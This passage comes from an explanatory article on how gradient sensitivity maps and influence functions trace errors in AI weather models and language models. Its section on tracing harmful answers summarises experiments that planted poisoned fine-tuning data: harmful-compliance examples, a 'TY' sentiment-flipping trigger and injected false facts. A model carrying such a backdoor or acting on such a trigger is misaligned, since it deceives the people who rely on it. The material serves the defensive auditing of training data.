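A relative error above 1 means a map is less accurate than a blank one, which would score exactly 1. In the adjoint's map for one test run, the early sensitivity formed a long band to one side of the target, along the edge of a current that later drifted into it. The Swin Transformer's map broke this band into patches of mixed sign, exaggerated the sensitivity near the target and showed little along most of the path. An auditor who used this map to decide where to check the starting temperatures would have looked in the wrong place.

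Chen and colleagues tested whether the perturbations that matter are too large for any gradient to describe by running a set of altered starting states through the simulation and through each network. Each network's gradients closely predicted that network's own response. The adjoint also predicted the simulation's response well, except for the largest alterations. So the Swin Transformer's map is wrong about the fluid even though it accurately describes the network. The same fault makes the network wrongly predict how uncertainty in the starting state spreads through the forecast.

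This can happen because training penalises wrong values and only indirectly constrains the slopes. The functions $x$ and $x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1 while that of the second varies between −9 and 11. The networks' faults can't all be ripples this fine, because their gradients held for changes of finite size. A likelier reason is that the training runs visit only some of the possible states, so the response to other departures is largely unconstrained. Chen and colleagues suspect that the networks' designs matter too, but they say that separating design from factors such as the number of weights would require controlled experiments.

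The experiment covers only one idealised flow, although the models ranked the same for other target regions and longer forecasts. The most accurate model also had the best map, so accuracy may be some guide to map quality, but it would have been a bad way to choose between the Swin Transformer and AFNO. The result also matters for maps of forecast error, because these multiply the residuals by the same Jacobian, so its errors carry over.

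### El Niño, where no adjoint exists

Most real forecasting problems have no trusted adjoint to compare with. Chen and colleagues used an existing network, CTEFNet, which forecasts sea surface temperature in part of the equatorial Pacific (the Niño 3.4 index) for the next 24 months. Its inputs are nine ocean and atmosphere fields from the previous 12 months, and its developers trained it on simulations from 18 climate models. Chen and colleagues computed the gradient of the forecast index for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021 and averaged the resulting maps.

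They used three checks in place of an adjoint. First, they tested whether the pattern was consistent between events. They kept only grid points where the average differed significantly from zero at the 5% level, and the pattern survived when they left out the extreme events of 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16 in turn. Second, they changed the sea temperatures and winds together, in patterns that had really occurred, and the gradients closely predicted CTEFNet's response. Third, they compared the maps with what oceanographers know about El Niño. From about nine months ahead, the forecast index rose with warmer water in the eastern tropical Pacific and with stronger westerly winds over the tropical Pacific. This fits the known feedback in which warm water weakens the trade winds and the weaker winds allow further warming. The index also rose with cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic, which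 earlier research had linked to El Niño.

Some of these checks are stronger evidence than others. The Swin Transformer's gradients also predicted its own responses, so passing that test doesn't show that a map is faithful. Consistency between events is only slightly stronger evidence, because a network can make the same mistake every time. Only the comparison with known physics is evidence about the real Pacific. It works best for dependencies oceanographers already knew about, so an unexpected patch on the map would still be only a hypothesis. Chen and colleagues call the result consistency with established dynamics, not direct validation.

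### Cyclone Xynthia

In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues used SFNO, an AI weather model, to forecast Xynthia, a storm that hit western Europe in February 2010, 36 hours ahead. They computed the gradient of the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay and compared it with maps for the same storm that Doyle and colleagues had made in 2014 with the adjoint of a physical model.

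The maps look very similar. In both, the wind energy depends most on a narrow filament of moisture running from west of the Azores towards Portugal, and both have an S-shaped pattern for the north–south wind off the Portuguese coast. The AI map is coarser and its peaks are generally lower. It also has a positive sensitivity high in the atmosphere. The researchers know of no physical reason for this and think it may be spurious.

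Baño-Medina and colleagues then ran the model twice, once with a scaled version of the sensitivity pattern added to the starting weather and once with it subtracted. Adding it strengthened the winds and subtracting it weakened them by a similar amount, so the response was close to linear over 36 hours. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), a notice from the lead author's research centre, CW3E, reports that the response closely resembled the physical model's.

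This is encouraging, but it covers only one storm, and the researchers describe the comparison as "purely qualitative". The two models start from different data, use different variables and grids, and calculate the wind energy slightly differently. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data. Baño-Medina and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the storm appeared in only 0.01% of the training samples and the training never optimised 36-hour forecasts specifically, which seems reasonable. They also suggest that the method could work beyond five days, because backpropagation doesn't assume linear growth. This is less convincing, because the gradient is still a local estimate even though the calculation runs through the full nonlinear network.

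Other comparisons have given worse results. Higgs and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Tian and colleagues, who compared two AI weather models with a conventional one. GraphCast's gradients were numerically exact, but they lacked the upstream structure expected from physics and overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold. NeuralGCM, which combines a physical core with learned parts, had noisy sensitivities across the levels of the atmosphere. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, the gradients of a climate model called cBottle matched changes in its own output well. But the sensitivity of the Earth's net radiation to sea temperature was 10 to 100 times larger in the Pacific than earlier work with physical models had found. A user should therefore check each weather model separately, and probably each variable.

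### Words can't change slightly

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a long list of numbers, its *embedding*. The input gradient describes how the model's output changes when these numbers shift slightly. But a word can't change slightly the way a temperature can, so almost none of the shifted lists correspond to any token, and the model did not encounter them in training.

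To estimate the effect of a swap, a user has to multiply the gradient $g$ by the whole difference between the two embeddings:

$$L(e_{\text{new}}) - L(e_{\text{old}}) \approx g \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the old word was (1, 0), the new one was (−1, 1), and the gradient was (0.2, 0.5). The estimated change in the loss is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. A jump of the same length in the steepest direction would give 1.2, but there may be no word in that direction. Many token maps show only the length of the gradient, so they can mark a word as important even if none of its plausible replacements would change the loss much. The estimate also assumes that the slope stays constant over the jump. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for curvature as well, and reports that it did best on all five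 measures in one set of tests.

Integrated gradients accounts for changing slopes, but on a language model its path usually starts from an embedding of all zeros and passes through points that match no token. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that the method performs poorly on language models, assigns too much influence to early words, and needs about 20 times as much computation as the paper's own method, but *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried.

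Results in *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) suggest that both could be right about the models they used. Edin and colleagues tested seven language models on FEVER, a set of claims to check against evidence. They removed tokens in order of their supposed importance and measured how much the output changed, with higher scores for larger changes. Integrated gradients scored from 0.03 to 0.54 across the models and beat gradient-times-input on four of the seven. The lowest and highest scores both came from models in the same family, Qwen-2.5.

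### How attention hides repeated information

Edin and colleagues also identify a reason gradients on language models can be too small. In an *attention* layer, the model gives each earlier position in the text a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the information, or *values*, at those positions.

In their example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If you remove the first position's score, softmax shifts its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The same happens if you remove only the second. If you remove both, the weight goes to the third position and the output drops to 0. A prompt that states the same fact twice could produce this pattern.

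The gradient has the same blind spot. When the values are single numbers, the rate at which the output $o$ changes with the score of position $j$ simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial a_j} = s_j\,(V_j - o)$$

where $s_j$ is the position's weight and $V_j$ its value. The rate is zero whenever the value equals the current average, however much weight the position has. Real softmax weights never reach exactly zero, so in practice the rate is just very small. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, for example, it is 0.0045 for the first position. The gradient with respect to the value itself is still about 0.5, so the loss of signal affects only the part of the calculation that decides where the model attends.

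The small gradient is correct if an auditor wants to know whether deleting one of the two statements would change the answer, but misleading if she wants to know what the answer is based on. Edin and colleagues compare the case to a firing squad in which two soldiers fire fatal shots. Both soldiers are responsible for the death, even though either shot alone would have killed the prisoner.

Their method, GIM, doesn't change the model's output, but it recalculates the softmax during the backward pass as if all scores were half as large. This spreads the weights more evenly, and in the example with scores of 4, 4 and 0 it more than triples the rate. GIM also makes two other adjustments to the backward pass. On FEVER it beat gradient-times-input on all seven models, in some cases by a wide margin (0.42 against 0.03 on the smaller Gemma-2). However, the researchers chose the degree of flattening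 partly from that model's FEVER results, so this comparison is biased in GIM's favor. They acknowledge that they can't prove the improvement comes from correcting the softmax effect, and on the smaller Qwen-2.5 the softmax adjustment sometimes made the results worse. A GIM map is no longer a gradient of the model, so it estimates contribution better but no longer describes the effect of small changes.

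### Gradient maps against random words

Removing most of the words from a text usually damages a model's output, whichever words are removed, so a map needs to be compared with random selections. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) made this comparison for seven language models with up to 8 billion weights. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of short and long film reviews, decide how two sentences relate logically, and sort news by topic. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that the map ranked highest, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. The map's *win rate* is the share of random selections it beat.

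The test covered 56 combinations of model, task and map, where each map was based on either gradients or attention weights. The map's win rate was below 50% in 18 of these combinations. Fourteen of the 18 used gradient maps, which was half of all the gradient maps tested. Some of these were close enough to 50% to be called no better than random, but the lowest was 29.5%. In the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the gradient map picked out "a" and "movie". Gradient maps can also do very well, with a win rate of 97.2% for Llama 3.1 on the sentence-pair task.

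The results also depend on how the test removes words. Basu and Chakraborty reran the test, replacing the unwanted tokens with tokens from other texts. The win rate of the attention map for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while that of the gradient map for the same model and task stayed at about 83%. Five of the 28 attention maps crossed the researchers' threshold for positive evidence when the method changed. The researchers also found no detectable correlation between a map's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked as important. A token map that looks sensible to a reader is therefore weak evidence that the model used those words.

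All of these models are small by current standards and the tasks are mostly classification, so the results don't establish how gradient maps perform on long answers from the largest models. But given these results, nobody should assume that a token map beats a random one without testing it.

### Checks a user can run

The check that takes the least compute is to make a change of realistic size, rerun the model and compare the result with the gradient's prediction. It helps to make the same change in both directions. In the one-output model from the beginning, raising $a$ by 0.1 lowered the loss by slightly less than the predicted 0.3. Lowering $a$ by 0.1 raises it by slightly more (0.345), and half the difference between the two resulting losses is exactly 0.3. The asymmetry comes from the curvature, and a large asymmetry means that the change is too big for the gradient to predict accurately.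 The user should also make large changes to parts that the map leaves blank. At $x = 2$ in the saturated function, small changes have no effect, as the gradient of 0 predicts, but lowering $x$ below 1 changes the output.

In weather models, such changes should preserve physical balances. Higgs and colleagues point out that altering one variable at one place can create a state that could never occur, so related variables should be changed together, as Chen and colleagues did for El Niño. Even then, this check tests only how the model responds. Users need something like the replacement experiments of Perkan and colleagues to find out whether a map points to errors that matter in actual forecasts.

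For text, the equivalent is to delete or substitute words. This also works for commercial models whose gradients are unavailable, as long as the provider reveals the probabilities of the output tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that masks one token or phrase at a time and measures the change in the log-probability of the answer. The user should compare the map with random selections of equal size, try both deletion and substitution, and remove all copies of repeated information together, because removing one copy at a time is subject to the same softmax compensation as the gradient.

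When part of a text is deleted, a model may behave strangely just because the remaining text is unnatural. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes and the model's training covered changes of that kind. Few existing models meet the second condition. One could retrain a model to cope with gaps, but Basu and Chakraborty object that the test would then describe a different model from the one in use. They suggest instead running two kinds of removal and trusting the map only where the results agree, which seems better for auditing a deployed model.

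Weight randomisation is a basic test of whether a sensitivity map depends on what the model learned. The user replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't reflect anything the model learned, and it probably traces features of the input such as coastlines or rare words. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a map can be trusted, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about the world.

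Comparing several models is useful mainly when the user wants to learn about the world rather than about one model. Chen and colleagues' four networks forecast the same fluid with similar accuracy but produced clearly different maps, so even without the adjoint, a user could have seen that most of the maps were wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since models trained on the same reanalysis may share its errors. If an auditor is studying one language model's mistake, disagreement with other models doesn't count against the map, because another model may depend on different words.

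## Which examples a model's error depends on

A sensitivity map, which holds the model's weights fixed, may show which words in a prompt a bad answer is sensitive to, but it doesn't show which training data led the model to answer that way. Researchers investigate the role of training data using the parameter gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight.

In the one-output model $f = 3a + 0.5b$, with $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and a reference value of 5, the input gradient is (−3, −0.5) and the parameter gradient is (−1, −2). They rank $a$ and $b$ differently because the entry for an input is the residual times its weight, and the entry for a weight is the residual times its input. Someone using the input gradient to decide which measurement to recheck would start with $a$. The parameter gradient shows that training on this example would move the weight on $b$ twice as far as the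 weight on $a$.

The parameter gradient of a language model is useful mainly for comparing examples. People can't read it entry by entry, because a single weight rarely has a meaning they can name.

### Gradient norm and dot product

The *norm* of a gradient is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example it is $\sqrt{1 + 4} \approx 2.24$. The norm has no direction, so we can't use it to link a bad output to particular training data.

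The *dot product* of two gradients can be used to estimate how a training step on one example changes the loss on another. Suppose the training data include an example with $a = 2$, $b = 0$ and a reference value of 5. The model gives 6, so the residual is 1 and the parameter gradient is (2, 0). Its dot product with the original output's gradient, (−1, −2), is 2 × (−1) + 0 × (−2) = −2. A training step on this example with a step size of 0.1 should therefore raise the loss on the original output by about 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. When the step is taken, the first weight falls to 2.8 and the original output falls from 4 to 3.8, which raises its loss from 0.5 to 0.72. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives the cosine similarity, here −0.45.

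One step at the end of training may be unrepresentative, so a method called TracIn adds up the dot products at several saved versions of the model, or *checkpoints*. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* that developers who publish a model usually release only the last checkpoint. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that uses cosine similarity instead of the dot product.

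### How influence accounts for the other examples

A dot product predicts the effect of one more training step. But if developers remove an example and retrain, the final weights also depend on the remaining examples. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a method from statistics that estimates the effect of the removal without retraining.

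Training looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R$ over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R + \epsilon L_z$ instead. The best weights shift by some small amount $\Delta$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon\, \nabla L_z(\hat\theta + \Delta) = 0$$

Before the shift, $\nabla R$ was zero. Moving the weights by $\Delta$ changes it by about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the *Hessian*, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes with each weight. The other term is roughly $\epsilon g_z$, where $g_z$ is the parameter gradient of the example before the shift. This leaves $H\Delta + \epsilon g_z \approx 0$, or

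$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} g_z$$

By the chain rule, the loss on the output under investigation changes by $g_q \cdot \Delta$, where $g_q$ is that output's parameter gradient. Removing the example is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so

$$L_q(\text{without } z) - L_q(\text{with } z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_q^{\mathsf T} H^{-1} g_z$$

A positive value means that removing the example would increase the error, so the example helps. (Some papers reverse the sign.)

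To see what the inverse Hessian does, suppose the weights 3 and 0.5 came from training on 400 examples, 100 of each kind in the table below. The last two columns compare each example with the original output, whose gradient is (−1, −2).

| $a$ | $b$ | Reference value | Parameter gradient | Dot product | $g_q^{\mathsf T} H^{-1} g_z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5 | (2, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | (−2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
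| 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0.5) | −1 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, −0.5) | 1 | 2 |

The dot product ranks examples with a reference value of 7 as the most helpful, but influence ranks those with a reference value of 1 highest. Retraining confirms the influence ranking. Removing an example with a reference value of 1 raises the loss by 0.00504, close to the predicted 2/400 (0.005), while removing one with a reference value of 7 raises it by only 0.00252.

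The two scores disagree because the training loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second (2 against 0.5). When an example is removed, the remaining examples hold the first weight more firmly, so the same pull moves it less. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides each pull by this curvature, which Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points.

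### Approximations for large models

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid writing it out. Software can multiply the Hessian by any list of numbers with about as much computation as a gradient takes, and repeating this gives a good approximation of $H^{-1}g_q$. A user computes this approximation once for each bad output and takes its dot product with the gradient of every training example.

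Schioppa and colleagues handled models with up to 300 million weights by keeping only the directions in which the training loss curves most. For larger models, researchers usually replace the Hessian with a matrix built from the training gradients. They add a small constant, called *damping*, to its diagonal so that it always has an inverse. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC treat layers separately and approximate each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices.

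Users who want to trace many outputs also need to store the gradients of the training examples. Methods such as LoGRA and TrackStar compress them with *random projection*, which replaces each gradient with a shorter list of random combinations of its entries. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses these lists further and keeps only the main directions of curvature. For a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million of its fine-tuning examples, the method's most accurate setting still needed about 1.3 terabytes of storage.

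### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Researchers can retrain small models many times on different subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the scores of its examples to predict the loss on a given output. They then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses across the subsets. Li, Le and colleagues report these correlations for GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, using about 233,000 training examples.

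| Method | Rank correlation with retraining | Storage | Time to trace 487 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| Dot product without curvature | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

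Curvature clearly matters, but even the best method ranks the subsets only moderately well. Part of the shortfall may come from the retrained models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that retraining on the same subset can give different outputs, so even perfect scores wouldn't reach a correlation of 1. In a smaller test, Li, Le and colleagues removed 50 examples one at a time from a set of 1,024 and measured the effects over 50 pairs of training runs. The correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA.

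Retraining a 70-billion-weight model hundreds of times for such a test is impractical, so for large models the same researchers trained for one more step on the top-ranked examples and checked whether the answer became more likely. LoRIF did better than LoGRA on this test too, but the effect of one extra step may differ from the effect of leaving the examples out from the start.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to check whether high-scoring examples are relevant at all. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain grammatical feature, or the sentences that supported a certain fact, and trained a second model on the remaining text. They then took test items that only the model trained on all the text got right, and checked whether the removed sentences were among the ten highest-scoring examples. The models were similar to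 GPT-2 and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

For phrases such as "there are few cars", removed sentences made up as much as 86% of the top ten. They made up at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexives (himself or herself), although BM25, an ordinary word-matching search, scored 100% on reflexives. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts. Comparing compressed gradients without curvature generally did worst.

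These percentages probably understate how much relevant data the methods found. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the feature, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a test of "himself". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten examples for a model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. But removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on such facts by only about 3 percentage points, from 20.5%, so the model may have learned many of them from less direct evidence.

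The main scores compare influence on the correct sentence with influence on an incorrect one that differs only in the feature under study. For reflexives and for words like "anymore", influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough. An auditor tracing a wrong answer could also compare influence on that answer with influence on the right one, provided she knows the right one.

### Tracing harmful and false answers

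Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue against tracing errors with parameter gradients, because the effect of one example is spread thinly over billions of weights. Their method, *representation gradient tracing*, uses the model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers it computes at each token. For the bad output and each training example, the method joins the representation of the last prompt token to the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first answer token. It then scores each training example by the cosine similarity between its joined list and that of the bad output. Each joined list describes both the prompt and how the model's internal state would have to change to produce the answer.

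The researchers tested this by planting bad data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 4,750 harmless examples and 250 planted ones in which the answer complied with a harmful request. The models then gave harmful answers to at least 99% of new harmful requests. For each of these answers, the researchers looked at the 100 training examples that each method ranked highest. Planted examples made up 98% to 100% of them for representation gradient tracing, 43% to 56% for LESS, and 6% to 23% for a standard influence estimate.

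In a second experiment, 5% of the training prompts began with a trigger, "TY", that changed the sentiment of the answer. The new method again scored nearly 100%. None of the other gradient methods exceeded 10%, and a random ranking would score 5%. A third experiment planted 100 false statements among 900 clean examples, for instance by replacing silver with sodium. The new method scored between 88% and 98%, and the best of the others scored 53%. On a 70-billion-weight model, the new method found harmful examples with 98.5% precision in about five hours.

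These are impressive results for finding planted data, but the planted examples shared features such as a trigger or a false claim. A method that finds similar examples can do very well on this test without estimating how each one affected the model. All six competing methods used parameter gradients, so the main comparison doesn't show whether a simple text search would have worked too. In the GPT-2 results above, similarity of representations barely predicted the effects of retraining, although that method lacked the gradient half of the new score.

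Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) provides a harder test, because nobody planted the behaviour and the researchers retrained the model. It studies OLMo 2 7B, an open language model trained on about 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After this training, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, when they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers averaged the difference in internal representations between the harmful answers and the earlier refusals, then ranked the training pairs by how closely they matched it.

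Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful answers by 63%, more than removing the same number chosen by LESS or by a language model judge. LESS and the judge did better with the smallest number of removals. Once the researchers had computed the average difference, ranking the pairs took 12 hours of GPU time, compared with 128 for LESS. This is good evidence that representations can be used to locate the data behind a behaviour, but it doesn't show that they work better than full influence estimates, because LESS leaves out the Hessian.

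Gradient methods have also passed a retraining test of this kind. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. It reports that training on high-influence examples led to a higher rate of misaligned answers than training on low-influence ones. Selecting examples by how wrong and assertive they were worked less well. However, the most influential examples differed between models, and the study found no convincing explanation of what made them influential.

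### Training that never reaches a minimum

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Large neural networks usually meet neither condition. Koh and Liang proposed approximating the loss near the final weights with a bowl-shaped function. They tested this on a small image network by removing each of the 100 most influential images in turn and retraining, and found that the estimates remained informative.

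*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) suggests that influence on a language model approximates the "proximal Bregman response" rather than the effect of retraining without the example. This response is roughly how the finished model would change if developers reduced one example's effect while keeping the weights and the other predictions close to their current values. That may be what a developer wants to know before making a small repair, but it is weaker evidence about where an error originally came from. The study checked its scores by training 270 small models with different data removed, but still cautions that the scores don't predict how large the effect of retraining would be.

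Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) defend the influence formula differently in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They follow an example's effect through the steps of training and find that the formula emerges as a limit, without assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped.

Adding up the estimates for individual examples can understate the effect of removing them as a group. In the 400-example model, the estimates for the 100 examples with a reference value of 1 add up to a predicted rise in loss of 0.5. Retraining without those examples raises the loss by 1.5, because the second weight falls to 0. The error can be worse when several examples carry the same information, since removing one of them may change nothing even if removing all of them has a large effect.

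### Differences between training runs

An example's influence score can depend on random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits in two ways that differed only in the order of two images. One image had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. If scores vary this much between runs, deleting the top-ranked examples may not have the expected effect when the model is retrained.

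Averaging over runs can also hide important differences. Panda and colleagues imagine one example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1%, and another whose removal raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but a developer who retrains once would prefer to delete the first example, while one who trains many models and keeps the best would prefer to delete the second.

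They therefore define an example's influence by how easily a statistical test could tell models trained with it from models trained without it. Their score, $\mu$, is the distance between the centers of two bell curves of equal width, measured in standard deviations. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the example's removal 26% of the time at $\mu = 1$ and 91% at $\mu = 3$.

Measuring this directly would take hundreds of training runs, so f-INE estimates it from one. At regular points in training, it records how well the test example's gradient matches the gradients of a random batch that includes the suspected data and those of another batch that excludes it. It then measures how far apart the two sets of values are, whereas LESS uses only averages.

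The researchers tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B after adding 50 instructions to the training data that portrayed Joe Biden negatively. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of these instructions, compared with 44% for LESS. Across three training runs, f-INE's scores varied 64% less on average. This is an improvement, but three runs are few, and repeated measurements within one run may not capture all the differences between runs. The algorithm also reports the largest value of $\mu$ over many possible cut-offs, so a few extreme values could greatly affect the score.

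Another option is to compute the scores for several trained models and average them, which *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* describes as common practice. The instability also varies by setting. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tables of data, reports a stability of 0.85 across runs and checkpoints for the influence rankings of individual training tasks. Combining the scores of tasks from the same source raised this to 0.91. The study also warns that two methods can disagree even when each gives stable rankings.

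### A preference for examples with a high loss

In the small model, every parameter gradient contains the residual as a factor. An example that the model fits perfectly has a gradient of zero and therefore no influence, while a badly fitted one can have a lot. *TAKE* (2026) calls the resulting problem "hard-sample bias". At the end of training, ordinary examples have gradients near zero, so noisy and difficult ones dominate *self-influence*, the estimated effect of each example on its own loss. (People also exploit this to search for mislabelled examples.)

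A zero score is correct for the removal of a single example that the model fits exactly. If the 400-example model had one more such example, removing it would leave the weights unchanged. But a zero score doesn't mean that the model learned nothing from the example, because it may fit the example now only because of earlier training. TracIn can partly account for this by using checkpoints from when the loss was still high.

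Answer length can also distort the scores. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* says that LESS uses cosine similarity to stop long answers from dominating, but Li, Zhao and colleagues measured larger gradients for short answers because they average the gradient over an answer's tokens. Cosine similarity removes differences in gradient size whether long or short answers have the larger gradients, but it can give too much weight to very short texts. When Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same size, 22% of the top-ranked examples for facts were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

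## Choosing what to audit

Influence scores help once somebody has found a bad output. An auditor with a thousand unchecked answers and time for a hundred checks first has to decide where to look, and she might let sensitivity guide her. She could reduce each item's gradient to a single number, such as the length of the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the prompt, and check the items with the highest numbers. This is a good plan only if four things are true:

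1. The gradients are faithful, which the sensitivity maps of some accurate models are not.
2. The model is wrong more often, or less predictably, on the items with high numbers.
3. A check on one of these items teaches the auditor more than a check on another item would.
4. The reference standard is right for these items, because a wrong answer key can make a good answer look bad.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, the model may be wrong more often on sensitive items, but an auditor who already knows it gets nearly all of them wrong learns very little from checking another.

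### Whether sensitive answers are wrong more often

We can expect sensitivity and error to be linked because, as *Inv-Entropy* (2025) points out, an ideal language model should respond similarly to prompts that mean the same thing. If a model answers Canberra to one wording of a question about Australia's capital and Sydney to another, we can tell that at least one answer is wrong without an answer key. But a stable answer may also be wrong, since the model may answer Sydney every time. Some sensitivity is desirable too, because inserting "not" into a question should often reverse the answer. The length of a gradient doesn't distinguish changes that preserve the meaning from changes that alter it.

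Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, tried to find where a model's reasoning goes wrong. In one of their examples, a model keeps track of football players who swap positions. It should conclude that Claire is now right midfielder, but it writes "left", which it gave a probability of 77%. Small random changes to the embeddings of the preceding text lowered this to 70%. Elsewhere in the same answer, the first word of "At the end of the match" had a probability of only 25%, because "After" or "Now" would have worked just as well, and the same changes barely affected it. Sensitivity to small changes can therefore help locate an error that a word's probability alone would not.

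Their best method computes the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability with respect to the embeddings, shifts every number in the embeddings by 0.0001 in the direction that makes the answer less likely, and runs the model again. Each token's score is the drop in its log-probability, and each sentence gets the score of its highest-scoring token. The researchers tested this on sets of 300 flawed answers that three models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, gave to maths and logic problems. The top-scoring tenth of sentences contained the first wrong step in 34% to 45% of the answers, while no competing method exceeded 31%. GPT-5.6 marked the wrong steps, and people who inspected 180 of the answers agreed with it 94% of the time.

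The method did much worse on false facts. When models wrote short biographies of celebrities, it ranked a false claim above a true one 58% to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A method that compares several versions of the same biography did so 78% to 89% of the time. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts often have little connection to the preceding text, so disturbing that text hardly affects them.

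Every answer in the main test contained an error, and the scores ranked sentences within each answer. Wen and colleagues caution that scores may not be comparable between questions. An auditor could use the scores to decide which part of a suspicious answer to read closely, but Wen and colleagues have not shown that the scores can help her choose which answers to check.

In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) try to predict whether a whole answer is wrong. They attach a fixed reply such as "Sure" to each question and compute the parameter gradient of the loss on that reply for each layer. They average these gradients separately for questions the model is known to have answered correctly and questions it got wrong. A small classifier then predicts whether the model will get a new question right, based on how closely the direction of its gradient matches these averages. Given one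 correct and one incorrect answer to trivia questions, the classifier ranked them in the right order 81% to 86% of the time across eleven models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The model's own confidence scored 73% to 79%, and semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 74% to 81%.

This result supports using gradients, but not the auditor's plan to rank items by gradient size. Kamat and colleagues designed the classifier to use only a gradient's direction, because its size fluctuates with things like the length of the text. Their account of the competing methods is also puzzling. They write that a classifier based on internal representations beats every method based on outputs, but in their main comparison it scores below plain confidence for all eleven models.

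The tests also used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the results look better than they would in most audits. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a pool are wrong and a classifier correctly classifies 76% of both the right and the wrong ones, which is roughly the reported accuracy. It would flag about 27% of the pool, and only 14% of the flagged answers would be wrong, though that is still nearly three times the rate in the whole pool.

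The link also varies between models and datasets. *CrossHallu* (2026) measured how well several gradient features separate invented answers from sound ones, and found that the results depended on both. Auditors therefore need to test the link on the model they are auditing before they rely on it.

### Confident errors

A sensitivity ranking is likely to miss errors that a model makes with confidence. Take a yes-or-no question and a model that turns an internal score $s$ into a probability of "yes":

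$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p)$$

At a probability of 50%, this rate of change is 0.25. At 99%, it is about 0.01, so the confident answer is 25 times less sensitive to the score. The formula does not contain the right answer, so this is equally true when the confident answer is wrong. (The full input gradient also depends on how strongly the score responds to the input, so there can be exceptions.)

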